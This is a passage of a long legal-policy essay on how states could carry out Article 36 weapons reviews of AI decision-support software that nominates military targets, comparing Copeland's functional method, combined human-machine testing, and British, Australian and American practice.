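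- Error rates for each step of target verification. Wolf divides the use of decision support into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. An average over all of them could hide a weak step.
- The expected operating conditions, and the weapons and other systems to which the force could connect the program. Both come from Blanchard and Bruun, as factors in risk.
- A chart of who can accept, change, reject or pass on an output, and where they verify it. This follows from Blanchard and Bruun's control architectures. Assaad and Dorsey list the mapping of decision points among the research that still needs doing.
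- The time and information available to each user. Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, raised both at the 2023 panel.
- The results of trials in which typical users work with the software at the planned pace. An audience member at the panel suggested a "human-machine certification" that would also cover how well operators understand the ways the system fails.
- Training records that cover the technology and the users' legal accountability, as Assaad and Dorsey propose.
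- Conditions of approval. The ICRC and Buchan both provide for these, and a combined review would extend them to staffing and time as well as terrain and weather.
- A plan for monitoring use after deployment. Van Diggelen recommended this because users can be creative in ways that designers cannot control.

The trials matter most because they supply the figures missing from a test of the software alone. The suggestion to hold them also has the weakest source, a question from the audience. Van Diggelen replied that there are ways to measure how people interact with a system and how they learn to work with it over time, and thought that the separate disciplines involved in testing should merge for AI. Checkers may not behave in a trial as they do in a war, and experiments on deference to machines are relevant to this.

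### Where the system ends

The most serious objection to the combined review is that a system with people in it has no clear boundary. It is easy to say what is part of a rifle, but an analyst's work also depends on informers, the instructor who taught the job and a colonel who may be impatient. People also change posts, so the team that took part in the trial may be gone when the war starts. A reviewer who has to consider all this may never finish, or may end up giving only general advice to be careful.

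Klonowska's later research strengthens the objection. *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (2026), a doctoral thesis drawing on interviews with American and Dutch military practitioners, describes software engineers who adjust AI systems near the front line when performance fluctuates. Klonowska uses the American Task Force 59 to show how a dashboard meant to give a single view of the battlefield can hide many systems supplied by many private companies.

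Militaries also experiment with preset thresholds for confidence scores, which estimate how likely an output is to be accurate. They do this partly so that users will reject the system less often. The engineer who sets such a threshold influences which names an analyst takes seriously. If nobody can separate human influence from the machine's, as Klonowska says, there seems to be no natural limit to what the review should cover.

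One reply is to draw the boundary around a decision. The review could start when the program issues an output about a possible target and end when someone with authority approves or rejects it. It would include everyone who can change, pass on, accept or reject the output in between, along with their rules and tools and the time they have. The informer and the instructor would stay outside, although the review file would record the data and training they provide. The colonel who sets the pace would be inside, and so would the engineer if the job includes changing the threshold during operations.

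Klonowska's criterion about decision-making and SIPRI's control architectures both suggest treating the people and the software as one system, but no rule of law requires it. It is a practical choice, much like treating a missile's sensor as part of the missile. The reviewer only has to measure what the person and the machine approve together, without separating the influence of one from that of the other.

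Staff turnover is a smaller problem if the reviewer approves roles and minimum conditions instead of particular people. An approval might cover any team in which two trained analysts check each name and have at least 20 minutes to do it. A commander who cannot meet those conditions would know that the approval does not cover the planned use.

Aviation offers a partial model. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, said at the 2023 panel that aviation has certified systems and a standard vocabulary shared by manufacturers, authorities and airlines. Van Diggelen added that aviation became safer through pilot training as well as better aeroplanes. But Pavlin also stressed that AI is harder to test than a system whose workings engineers fully understand, because it relies on statistics, which bring uncertainty.

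For the same reason, Pavlin doubted that anyone could test thoroughly enough, because showing that a system is right in 99.9% of cases would mean trying it in almost every possible situation. Van Diggelen agreed that normal levels of confidence are out of reach for AI, and noted that the person in the loop can also cause unforeseen situations. These are strong arguments that testing can't guarantee how a system will perform, but a reviewer can learn something useful from much less testing. If the testers planted 50 wrong names in a trial, the careful checkers in the invented example would reject about 40 and the hurried ones about 10, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

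The objection is harder to answer when the system changes over time. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that engineers constantly update the interface, data and models, and that updated AI systems usually cannot be adequately tested. An approval may therefore soon cover a combination of software and people that is no longer in use.

Users can also change the system without new code. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Project Maven, an American program that began as a tool for analysing video until operators experimented with it and began using it for targeting. They call this "intention creep" and think it should trigger a fresh review. A combined review at least records the users' original role, so a later reviewer could see that it had changed. It does not by itself establish who should watch for changes, or how large a change must be to require a fresh review. Damian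 Copeland, a legal scholar who supports reviews throughout a system's life, starts from the functions the system performs.

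## The case for reviewing each function over the life of the system

Copeland, a colonel and legal officer in the Australian Defence Force, developed this functional approach for autonomous weapons. In a doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, Copeland concluded that the traditional review is not enough to determine whether such weapons are lawful, because reviewers do not consider in detail the rules governing how a force attacks.

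Sanders and Copeland, in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, illustrate the gap with a heavy machine gun. If a soldier fires it, the reviewer examines the gun and presumes that the soldier will obey the law. The review leaves out the duties to spare civilians, take precautions and accept surrender, because the soldier and the state are responsible for them. If the army mounts the same gun on a machine that defends itself autonomously, the reviewer has to assess those duties in detail, because software has taken over the soldier's task and the reviewer can no longer presume that a person will perform it lawfully.

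Decision support transfers only part of such a task to a machine. A program may identify a building as a likely command post, but an analyst still decides whether to accept that identification. The argument therefore applies only to whatever the program does in practice in place of the analyst, which is hard to know in advance.

### What the functional step adds

Copeland set out a short version of the method in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), published by a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. The reviewer keeps the traditional steps and adds a functional one, which concentrates on the software. It covers only those functions that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions regulate. For each function, the reviewer may work through eight elements:

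1. Identify the IHL rules that govern the function.
2. Identify the standard of compliance that the function has to meet.
3. Identify the operational context in which the system will perform it.
4. Obtain the relevant technical, functional and performance data.
5. Analyse the legal risk of the intended use in each context.
6. Determine how much human control the function needs to be lawful.
7. Confirm who is responsible.
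8. Identify any problems of reliability, predictability or explainability that raise legal risk.

The evidence comes from tests in realistic scenarios that vary in terrain, weather and tactics. Sanders and Copeland suggest recording the results in a matrix. One line might cover the ability to tell a civilian object from a military objective, with entries for light, distance, obstructions and whether the ground is open or built up. In their example, a drone meets the required standard from 300 metres in clear conditions, but only from 30 metres if smoke or cloud obscures the object. The reviewer would then restrict the drone's use for that task.

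They also describe an earlier proposal by Copeland and Luke Reynolds to test the system in stages. Testers would first review the code, then run virtual trials and then physical ones, assessing each legal task separately. Engineers could correct a weakness early or program the system to require a human decision where it occurs.

The standard of compliance is harder to set. Sanders and Copeland start from the *Galić* case, in which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for a "reasonable belief" that a person or object was a lawful target. They write that a state may demand more of a machine, but they do not propose a figure. Because a test produces an error rate over many targets, somebody also has to decide what rate would make it reasonable for a person to believe the system's output about one target.

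### Three stages, from design to service

Copeland would also spread the review over the system's life. In the informative stage, lawyers tell the system's designers and developers what international law requires of the state. Sanders and Copeland suggest this may mean taking part in state-sponsored research, for instance at DARPA, the American defence research agency. A lawyer who joins the designers of a nomination tool at this stage could ask them to have it record every recommendation and the data behind it. Building this in early is presumably much easier than adding it later.

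The determinative stage comes before the force uses the system in armed conflict and includes both the traditional steps and the functional one. The governance stage then continues while the system is in service, to monitor whether its use remains lawful.

The governance stage partly settles who should watch for changes, which the combined review left open. Sanders and Copeland would let lawyers in the field assess small operational changes, building on the earlier review, and send significant ones to the strategic level of government. Participants at a symposium described in the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* considered a scenario in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors no longer recognise them, and the software needs an update, perhaps within hours. Deciding which changes need a new review is a separate problem.

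Article 36 supports some stages better than others. The informative stage fits the article's words "study" and "development", and the determinative stage fits "acquisition or adoption". The governance stage begins after adoption, so it fits the text less well. A lawyer can argue that a major update makes the software "new". But monitoring a system that has not changed needs another legal basis, such as the general duty to ensure respect for IHL that the ICRC relies on.

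Continuous review also overlaps with the work of the lawyers who advise commanders during operations. *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Sanders and Cavdarski, Lieber Institute, 2024) lists the boundary between the two jobs among the main challenges that autonomy poses. It also found that the independence of reviews was a recurring theme in states' submissions to the UN talks. Independence could suffer in the informative stage, since a lawyer who has spent two years shaping a program may be reluctant to reject it. Having a different lawyer make the final determination would help, if the ministry has a second one with the technical knowledge.

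Australia wrote the functional step into its internal guide and planned to try it out for 12 to 24 months from March 2024.

### Lewis's sixteen elements

Some of these concerns appear in an earlier checklist of 16 "elements or properties of interest or concern", which Dustin Lewis, research director of Harvard Law School's programme on international law and armed conflict, published on the ICRC's blog in 2019. Lewis did not claim that the law requires reviewers to consider any of them. The list covers any weapon, means or method of warfare that involves AI, so it applies to decision support if the tool counts as a means or method.

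Lewis did not group the elements, but four of them concern people. The reviewer assesses whether:

- humans keep their legal agency, meaning their role as the ones who act under the law;
- an investigator could still attribute the use to a state and to an individual, such as a commander;
- the human intent and knowledge on which legal responsibility depends are still present;
- only humans make the value judgements that IHL requires.

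Another six are mainly about procedures. Can investigators reconstruct afterwards what the software did, with which inputs, and who adopted them? Can the force monitor the system continuously and set thresholds for switching it off or reviewing it again? Will the force stop using the system if a critical safety feature degrades? Does it limit improvisation, and does it plan maintenance in anticipation of failures? The limit on improvisation is relevant to the "intention creep" of Project Maven.

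The remaining six concern the software: whether anyone can explain its use, how its models represent the world, what biases can arise, how its components depend on one another, whether it uses proxies for legally relevant characteristics, and whether it causes what Lewis calls "normative inversion".

Proxies and normative inversion matter a good deal in target nomination. A proxy might be a pattern of phone calls that the program treats as a sign of membership in an armed group. Normative inversion happens when software in effect treats everyone as a lawful target, although the law presumes that people are civilians. A program that must produce 100 names a day could drift towards this without anyone intending it. If only 60 people fit the pattern well, the program fills the other 40 places with the people who fit it next best.

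Lewis lists topics for a review but does not supply tests for them. A reviewer could tick the item on human agency after reading in a manual that an analyst approves each name. Some readers asked for more. In a comment under the post, one considered an AI-enhanced weapon that recommends targets to an operator. The reader asked how certain the operator must be before acting, and whether the state should require the system to do as well as a person who does everything feasible to distinguish civilians from fighters, or better. The reader also asked how a review would treat the difficulties people have with the way a screen displays information. These questions apply almost unchanged to a nomination tool.

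### "War algorithms" and the example of cyber weapons

A reviewer of software that affects targeting needs to apply the law of targeting as well as the law of weapons. Vestner and Rossi argue in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* that this holds for AI systems that forces use "in relation to targeting", which seems to include decision support. They also find that the technical and legal assessments of such systems merge. In a traditional review, a lawyer can consider a failure rate after an engineer reports it, but a lawyer has to help choose the test for whether a classifier distinguishes ambulances from troop carriers well enough.

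The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), by Vestner and Borgesano, is worded more narrowly than Vestner and Rossi's 2021 argument. It would include targeting rules in the review when systems "autonomously perform targeting law assessments based on AI". A program that labels a building as a military objective arguably does this, but one could also say that the analyst performs the assessment and the label is only evidence, like a photograph. The 2021 argument therefore supports reviewing decision support more clearly.

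The 2025 article is more useful on practice because it draws on reviews of cyber weapons, where reviewers have already dealt with software that changes quickly. Vestner and Borgesano note that programmers usually tailor a cyber tool to a particular operation or target and may have to modify it often, even during hostilities. Reviews are therefore less formal than for conventional weapons, and the military lawyers advising on the operation may be enough to conduct them. Germany conducts its legal reviews of cyber means alongside operational planning, together with the precautions the law requires before an attack. Vestner and Borgesano think this could be a useful model for AI.

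They also conclude that a state should review civilian software that it acquires for use in conflict, and that reviewers should apply more diligence to systems that learn, because their results are less predictable. Armed forces could test AI in laboratories like the "cyber ranges" where they practise digital attacks, although simulations that replicate reality are hard to build.

The German model may suit decision support less well than cyber weapons. If programmers build a cyber weapon for one operation, the lawyer can examine the weapon and its target together. But a nomination tool serves hundreds of attacks, and the lawyer advising on one of them sees only a single name. Merging the review with operational advice would then lose the main benefit of a review, which is that it can find patterns of error across all the attacks. Merging them might still work for local adjustments if another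 office has already tested the basic program.

### Starting from the function instead of the label

Much of the debate about decision support has been over whether a nomination tool is a means of warfare, a method or neither. Netta Goussac, a researcher at SIPRI, and Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, would give the question less weight. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), they warn that an "overly narrow or legalistic approach" to whether and how a state conducts a review may limit the review's usefulness. They have in mind disputes over whether a capability is "new", whether it is a "weapon, means or method", and whether the review should cover only what the law prohibits or also the circumstances in which use would be lawful.

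They instead propose extending Copeland's approach from autonomous weapons to military AI in general. The reviewer analyses what a capability does, determines whether any international law regulates those functions, and assesses whether the capability can comply. Their survey of military AI covers intelligence, logistics, and command and control, which they take to include targeting. So the extension to decision support is their own, although they do not work through an example. The extension also brings in more law, since a system may fall under human rights law, environmental law, the law of the sea or space law.

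This approach also works for a nomination tool that someone later connects to a gun, because the law of targeting is relevant to the tool's functions both before and after the connection. The connection changes the risk and the human control the function needs, but both are already among Copeland's eight elements.

However, a threshold of regulation "in any way" would cover a great deal. IHL also governs how a force treats the wounded and prisoners, so software that schedules ambulances or allocates places in a prison camp would qualify. Few states review even their weapons, so states would need to set priorities, perhaps with Klonowska's criteria or by the likely danger to civilians. Copeland's step is narrower because it considers only functions that targeting rules regulate.

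Goussac and Liivoja are also recommending a practice more than they are interpreting Article 36. A state that wants to know its minimum duty under the treaty still has to decide what "means" and "method" include. The United States could reply that its policy covers only weapons. The recommendation will appeal mostly to states that already want useful reviews.

Goussac and Liivoja treat the review as one part of a larger decision. If the reviewer finds the normal use unlawful, that finding should override any advice in favour of using the system. If the reviewer finds it lawful, officials may still refuse it on technical, ethical or strategic grounds. Reviewers also depend on companies for performance data, and contracts or trade secrets can prevent those companies from sharing it. A functional review cannot get past its fourth element without that data.

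The article previewed *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, which the two were preparing with Copeland, Jevglevskaja, Sanders and Wolf. Sanders and Cavdarski describe how an earlier list of possible good practices was developed. Researchers read what states had submitted to the UN talks on autonomous weapons between 2013 and 2023, and reduced it to six themes and then 18 points. Officials, academics and people from industry discussed these in Sydney in March 2023 and produced a list of 30 elements. The submissions showed disappointingly little development in states' positions on legal review over the decade.

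That work concerned autonomous weapons, but the same discussions have started to cover decision support. At a third expert meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, governments presented their practice on AI-enabled capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). In April 2026, the ICRC convened lawyers, soldiers and engineers in Kyiv to discuss weapons that small, scattered teams develop and modify. The discussion included how AI decision support affects the duty to review, according to HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development, Acquisition, Deployment* (2026).

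### The method applied to a nomination tool

Consider an invented tool that finds objects in aerial images, classifies them, ranks the military ones and estimates the civilian harm from attacking each. Copeland designed the functional step for weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so applying it here is an extension. A reviewer might begin with a table like this:

| Function | Main legal rules | What to test | What the user still does |
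| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding objects | Precautions, including the duty to verify targets | How often the tool misses objects or people, by terrain, weather and distance | Looks for what the tool may have missed |
| Classifying them | Distinction, and the presumption of civilian status in case of doubt | Wrong labels for each type of object and place | Decides whether the evidence supports the label |
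| Ranking them | The duty to choose the less dangerous target for civilians if the military advantage is similar | Whether the order takes account of danger to civilians | Decides what to examine first and when to stop |
| Estimating civilian harm | Proportionality and precautions | Estimates against known outcomes | Judges whether the harm would be excessive |

Reviewing each of the tool's functions separately is useful even before testing. For example, Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who can choose between several military objectives, for a similar advantage, to select the one whose attack endangers civilians least. A tool that ranks objectives only by military value could lead planners to choose one whose attack endangers civilians more. A reviewer might otherwise miss this problem, because ranking looks like administrative work that no law governs.

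The classifier shows why Copeland includes the operational context. Suppose the classifier recognises 95% of military objects and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it flags 950 military objects and 10 civilian ones, so about 1% of its flags are wrong. In a city with 1,000 military objects and 99,000 civilian ones, it flags 950 military objects and 990 civilian ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. A reviewer who recorded only the 95% and 1% rates would miss this difference.

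Functions that pass their individual tests can also fail when used together. If the tool does not find a family living above a workshop, the harm estimator may work exactly as it did in testing and still estimate that nobody will be hurt. The reviewer therefore has to test the whole sequence as well as each function.

The functional and combined reviews are mostly alike so far. Both require realistic tests, attention to the operating conditions, an account of who decides what, and a new review when the system changes. The functional review is better at assessing the software because it links every test to a legal rule. It also makes updates easier to review, since the reviewer need not repeat every test of the classifier when the ranking changes.

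They differ on the work left to the user. Copeland's functional step focuses on the software, and the traditional review rests on the presumption that people will obey the law. A reviewer could therefore approve the classifier without finding out whether the analysts who handle its 1,940 flags behave like the careful checkers or the hurried ones. A supplier might even benefit from saying that its classifier only makes suggestions, because the analyst then formally does the classifying and the software seems to need less scrutiny.

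Reviewers should also avoid assigning too much to the software. *Autonomous weapon systems*, by a University of Queensland research group, criticises arguments that treat an autonomous weapon as a stand-in for the human operator. On the more natural reading, it says, the duties of distinction and proportionality remain with the people who plan and decide upon attacks, and those people must take the weapon's expected behaviour into account. This applies even more strongly to decision support, where a person approves the target. Strictly speaking, so, the harm estimator cannot comply with the rule on proportionality. It can only give a planner an estimate that makes compliance easier or harder, and the reviewer should ask whether a planner can rely on it for that purpose.

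Neither problem rules out the method. Two of the eight elements concern human control and responsibility, and Sanders and Copeland want reviewers to consider the degree of human input to targeting decisions. A reviewer could list verification as a separate function that the analyst and the program perform together, and test it with real analysts working at the planned pace. The review of that function would then assess the human and machine as a combined system. It would also be slower and more expensive, because engineers can rerun a classifier on stored images overnight but have to bring the analysts back for another shift.

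## What defence ministries review in practice

No ministry seems to have published a rule that clearly requires a legal reviewer to test decision support software together with its users. The United Kingdom comes closest, in a directive on AI rather than in its description of weapon reviews. Australia has adopted Copeland's functional step but has not published the text. The United States reviews weapons and, separately, the operations that use them, but neither review clearly covers a tool that nominates targets.

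Ministries have told their staff to do all of this, but there is much less evidence that the staff do it, because governments rarely release a review or even confirm that one took place.

### The United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2016 account, *UK Weapon Reviews*, includes software for processing target data among its examples and is unusually specific about who conducts the reviews. Three military lawyers, one each from the navy, army and air force, carry them out at a defence think tank outside the three services' chains of command. They usually stay for three years, and all have operational experience.

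The British defence ministry carries out reviews when it commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular product, and when the finished product enters service. It reviews a system again if the system's use or capability later changes. This rule suits decision support well because it would require a new review if analysts began choosing targets with a program meant for sorting video, as happened with Project Maven, even if nobody had altered the code.

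The procurement team must hand over all relevant documents, including results from trials, live firing and computer modelling. The lead lawyer lists these in footnotes so that later readers can see what the conclusions are based on. The lawyer also sends the draft advice to the procurement team to check the technical description. A second lawyer must also approve and sign the advice.

This procedure does not specifically cover users' training, workload or behaviour. A lawyer could still ask about them, because the ministry takes "means or method of warfare" to include how forces use weapons and conduct warfare.

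The lawyers also write "non-reviews", which record a decision that an item needs no review, as they might decide for a new tactical radio. They still consider whether the item changes a platform enough to require a new review of that platform. A digital map might therefore get a non-review even if a missile that later uses it to navigate gets a full review.

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) names decision support explicitly. It covers "mission tactics engines", tools that develop courses of action, and software that recognises objects in surveillance data. The directive sets rules for AI projects but does not provide a procedure for legal review. Teams must seek legal advice at the beginning of a project and at any relevant later stage, but the section on law does not mention Article 36.

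The most relevant rule, in the chapter on human and AI teams, requires project teams to analyse which functions fall to people and which to the AI in every mode of operation. The ministry says this analysis is partly meant to provide evidence for "safety cases and legal reviews". This may be the closest any published national policy comes to a combined review, because it gives the lawyer an account of the users' role.

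An account of the role does not measure how well people perform it, but other parts of the directive would help with this. Teams must involve users in testing, including after software updates and AI retraining. They should also plan training that helps users judge how far to trust the system in different conditions.

The directive uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. It recommends, but does not require, one of its best ideas for decision support. If an AI gives "advice" to an operator, the British project team should identify what other sources of information the operator has and where they come from, to understand how much influence the AI may have. A reviewer would want to know, for example, if an analyst's second source is a map drawn from the same satellite image the AI used, because the analyst then has, in effect, only one source.

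Senior approval depends on a rating of ethical risk, and the most serious cases go to the ministry's top officials, or occasionally to ministers. AI in "kinetic effects" gets special attention, as do novel and contentious applications. A program that only nominates targets may not count as AI in kinetic effects, but it would probably count as contentious.

The ministry's cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were still in development in November 2024. The ministry expects teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will.

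### Australia

Australian Department of Defence staff, and contractors whose terms require it, must consult the department's lawyers at every formal decision point in the study, development, acquisition or adoption of "new or materially modified weapons, means and methods of warfare". The legal review must take place before the item enters service. These requirements appear in an internal instruction that the department released under freedom of information rules.

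The wording is wide enough to cover a nomination tool, if someone recognises the tool as a means or method. It is a little weaker than the British rule on changes of use, because using an unmodified program for a new purpose does not materially modify it. A lawyer would have to argue that the new use is itself a new method.

The department's guide for its reviewers is internal, but Copeland described its structure for the Lieber Institute in March 2024. One part covers definitions, the process and individual responsibilities. Another explains the traditional steps to legal officers. The last adds the functional step for "new and emerging technology", including autonomous weapons. The trial of that step should have ended by March 2026, and no results seem to be public. It is also not public whether the guide's definitions cover software that only recommends targets.

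The newest document, the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), requires staff to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity on "AI in a weapon system", to determine whether it needs an Article 36 review and at what stages. The policy covers all defence AI, and the department hopes AI will help commanders make sense of growing volumes of data. But the passage on legal reviews does not mention decision support.

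That omission does not narrow Australia's treaty duty, and the same passage acknowledges that the duty extends to means and methods. But a project officer buying a nomination tool may read the heading "AI in weapon systems", decide that the tool is not a weapon system, and never ask a lawyer whether Article 36 applies.

The policy is stronger on users, but it treats them as a matter for management. One identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, is accountable for a system at each stage of its life. That officer must choose an appropriate "control model" for how the user and the AI interact, and make sure that users have training and support in proportion to the risk. When responsibility passes to another officer, the two must document the handover, including the limits of the control model. All of this would be useful in a combined review file. The policy does not require the officer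 to give it to the reviewing lawyer, although Copeland's functional step would give the lawyer a reason to ask for it.

Some Australian commentators think safeguards already lag behind the military's use of AI. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* warns that operators under pressure drift from assessing evidence to confirming recommendations. It says this is in tension with Article 36, which it reads as requiring informed human judgement in targeting. Article 36 contains no such requirement, but the worry about drift is reasonable, and a reviewer would discover it only by looking for it.

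### The United States

American policy limits legal reviews to weapons and weapon systems. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, reproduces a US government statement describing at least two stages of review. Lawyers first evaluate whether the law of war prohibits the use of a new weapon "per se". Later they review each specific operation that employs weapons.

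The initial American question, whether a weapon is prohibited per se, is narrower than the one in Article 36, which also covers use that is unlawful only in some circumstances. A weapon that is lawful on open ground but unlawful in a crowded city is not prohibited per se. The United States leaves its use in the city to the review of the operation.

Legal review of each operation works less well for a program that nominates targets, because no one reviews the program itself before use and a lawyer cannot judge its error rate from one operation. A ministry that promises to review every operation also needs a great many lawyers to keep up with targeting at the pace the United States reports from Iran.

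A separate directive, 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapons. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the Department of Defense reissued it on 25 January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to The Strategist, weapons that select and engage targets autonomously need senior-level review.

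The directive therefore considers the people who use a system, at least in the system's design. But it applies to weapon systems, so a nomination tool in a headquarters seems to fall outside it until somebody builds the tool into a weapon system.

In January 2026 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, adopted an AI strategy that emphasises speed and lethality. The strategy calls for "any lawful use" of AI and directs officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment. It does not repeal the duty to review weapons, but if lawfulness is the main limit on use, much depends on who checks it and when. For decision support, the lawyers who advise on operations do most of that checking, after the software is in service.

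### Other governments, and a comparison

At a 2024 side event, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch argued that reviews strengthen accountability and public support for defence purchases. He also argued that they make weapons more reliable, because manufacturers build to the limits that reviewers set. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) describes the event in *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing* (2024).

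This second benefit would help with decision support, where a reviewer might insist that a screen show the evidence both for and against a match. But the Dutch definition covers instruments intended to cause harm or damage, and a list of names is not such an instrument. At the same event, SIPRI's Vincent Boulanin said that Article 36's references to means and methods could bring AI decision support within the duty to review.

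Canada took a middle position on cyber capabilities, a related kind of software, in a 2022 statement that also appears on the CCDCOE page. It accepted that the duty of legal review applies to some of them but not all. A government that accepts this has agreed that code can need a legal review without being a weapon in the ordinary sense, but it still has to decide which code needs one.

The table compares the three countries with the most detailed public rules.

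| | What triggers a review | Who conducts it | Is decision support named? | What is asked about users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Three procurement milestones, and any change in use or capability | Three military lawyers, two of whom sign each review | Not by that name in the review procedure, which lists software for processing target data; yes in JSP 936 | Nothing specific in the review procedure; JSP 936 requires an analysis of the division of work, partly as evidence for legal reviews |
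| Australia | New or materially modified weapons, means and methods | Legal officers in the defence organisation | Not in the published passage on Article 36 | Human control and responsibility, if the reviewer follows Copeland's functional step; training is the Accountable Officer's job |
| United States | New weapons, then each operation that uses weapons | Government lawyers | No; the rules concern weapons and weapon systems | Directive 3000.09 requires designs that leave room for appropriate human judgement |

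The British and Australian entries for users both draw on two documents with different purposes. Whether a review combines the two depends on whether the lawyer asks the project team for its analysis and has time to read it, which no published rule can determine.

### Meetings of reviewers, from Sydney to Kyiv

Officials who conduct reviews have shared their experience in private for about a decade. The British ministry held what it called the first international forum on weapon reviews in autumn 2015, with 14 states. Australia began its own series of meetings on autonomous weapons in Sydney in March 2023, and that first meeting produced the list of 30 elements of good practice.

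Copeland chaired the second Australian meeting, held in Sydney in April 2024. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts attended from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Government experts spent the first day describing how their countries review autonomous weapons and AI-enabled capabilities more generally. Israel, whose use of Lavender and Gospel has strongly shaped the debate, did not take part. The participants were like-minded states, so their agreement is weak evidence of what states generally accept.

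Wolf and colleagues discussed two themes that bear directly on decision support. The first was the difference between reviewing a weapon or means and reviewing a method, which largely determines whether a reviewer looks at procedures. The second was whether a legal review is an outcome, where the lawyer signs a finding and closes the file, or a process, where the lawyer stays involved while engineers update the software and analysts learn how it behaves. They also observed that the practice of reviewing weapons at all "remains far from universal".

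In August 2024, Australia submitted a working paper on this work, listed by UNODA, to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Australia and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security then organised the third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025. Its stated aim was to improve reviews through the voluntary sharing of national practice. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* summarises the governments' presentations. These are useful evidence of how officials understand their own procedures, but weaker evidence of how a lawyer handled any particular system, because governments choose what to present.

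Participants in the ICRC's exchange in Kyiv on 15 April 2026 asked how reviews fit with the larger role of people outside the traditional arms industry, and how reviews can remain effective when developers update a system continually instead of delivering a fixed product. The published procedures hardly address these conditions.

The British milestones are tied to a ministry's decisions, first to fund a project, then to buy a product, then to put it into service. A small workshop that changes its targeting software in response to the previous night's jamming makes none of these decisions. The closest British equivalent is the procedure for urgent purchases, in which a lawyer may give a review orally and follow it with fuller written advice. That could be fast enough if someone in the workshop knows to contact the lawyer.

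Lewis, who drew up the list of 16 elements in 2019, took part in the exchange. According to HLS PILAC, the Harvard programme he works for, he stressed that people using AI must still carry out the duties in IHL with "sufficient cognitive agency". Someone should be able to explain how this works in practice for each duty. That is more demanding than the 2019 item on human agency. For the duty to verify a target, the reviewer would have to explain what the analyst knows, what they can check, and whether they have time to check it.

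Lewis also introduced a structured tool, then still in development, for this kind of analysis. The Harvard account describes the questions participants explored but reports no agreed answers.

### Legal review in the international texts

States have endorsed legal reviews several times without agreeing on what the reviews should contain. Goussac and Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, find references to legal reviews in two texts on military AI: a political declaration on responsible use and the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit in Seoul. Australia cites both texts among the commitments that its 2026 policy implements. Neither text is a treaty, and a ministry cannot tell from a reference to legal reviews whether it should review its nomination tools.

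The more detailed work has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The treaty's expert group has devoted a substantial part of its discussions of autonomous weapons to legal reviews, according to another article from the Lieber Institute, and its 2023 consensus report includes a passage on them. According to the same article, the ICRC has emphasised how hard autonomous weapons are to review, while pressing for new prohibitions. These positions are compatible, because someone who doubts that reviewers can predict what a system will do has a reason to want a rule that does not depend on their prediction.

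*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the draft that the group discussed in 2025. Most states supported a requirement of "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that IHL already implies such a requirement, while the United States regarded control and judgement as useful guidance rather than existing legal obligations.

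The disagreement over whether the law already requires human control matters because an Article 36 review tests a capability against binding law. If the law does require it, a reviewer who finds that analysts approve every name without reading it has found a legal defect in the expected use. If human control is only good practice, the same finding matters only as evidence that the force may break another rule, such as the duty to verify targets. A cautious reviewer would still investigate in that case, but a hurried reviewer would have less reason to do so.

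On 20 November 2026, the convention's review conference extended the drafting work to 2028 without agreeing to negotiate a new protocol, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The conference left the expert group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. Reviewers therefore have no new treaty rule to apply. Even a binding result might not cover decision support, because the talks concern autonomous weapons.

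Human Rights Watch wrote *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) as a briefing for the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. The group asked states to develop common good practices on testing, legal reviews and auditing. It also called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until stronger safeguards exist.

Human Rights Watch supports legal reviews but doubts that they can achieve much under present conditions. It argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, so neither the reviewer nor the commander has adequate information. A ministry could follow a perfect procedure and still approve a tool on poor evidence.

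### Secret reviews and public rules

When states negotiated Additional Protocol I, some proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons. The idea found little support, and Article 36 left the task to each state. No outside body checks whether a state has reviewed a weapon or how well it did so.

Governments have a fair reason for keeping the results confidential, because a useful review records when a system fails and an enemy could exploit that information. If a classifier stops recognising vehicles under netting, for example, an enemy who read the conditions of approval could use netting to hide its vehicles. The British defence ministry says that openness will always have limits because reviews deal with classified material on how weapons perform.

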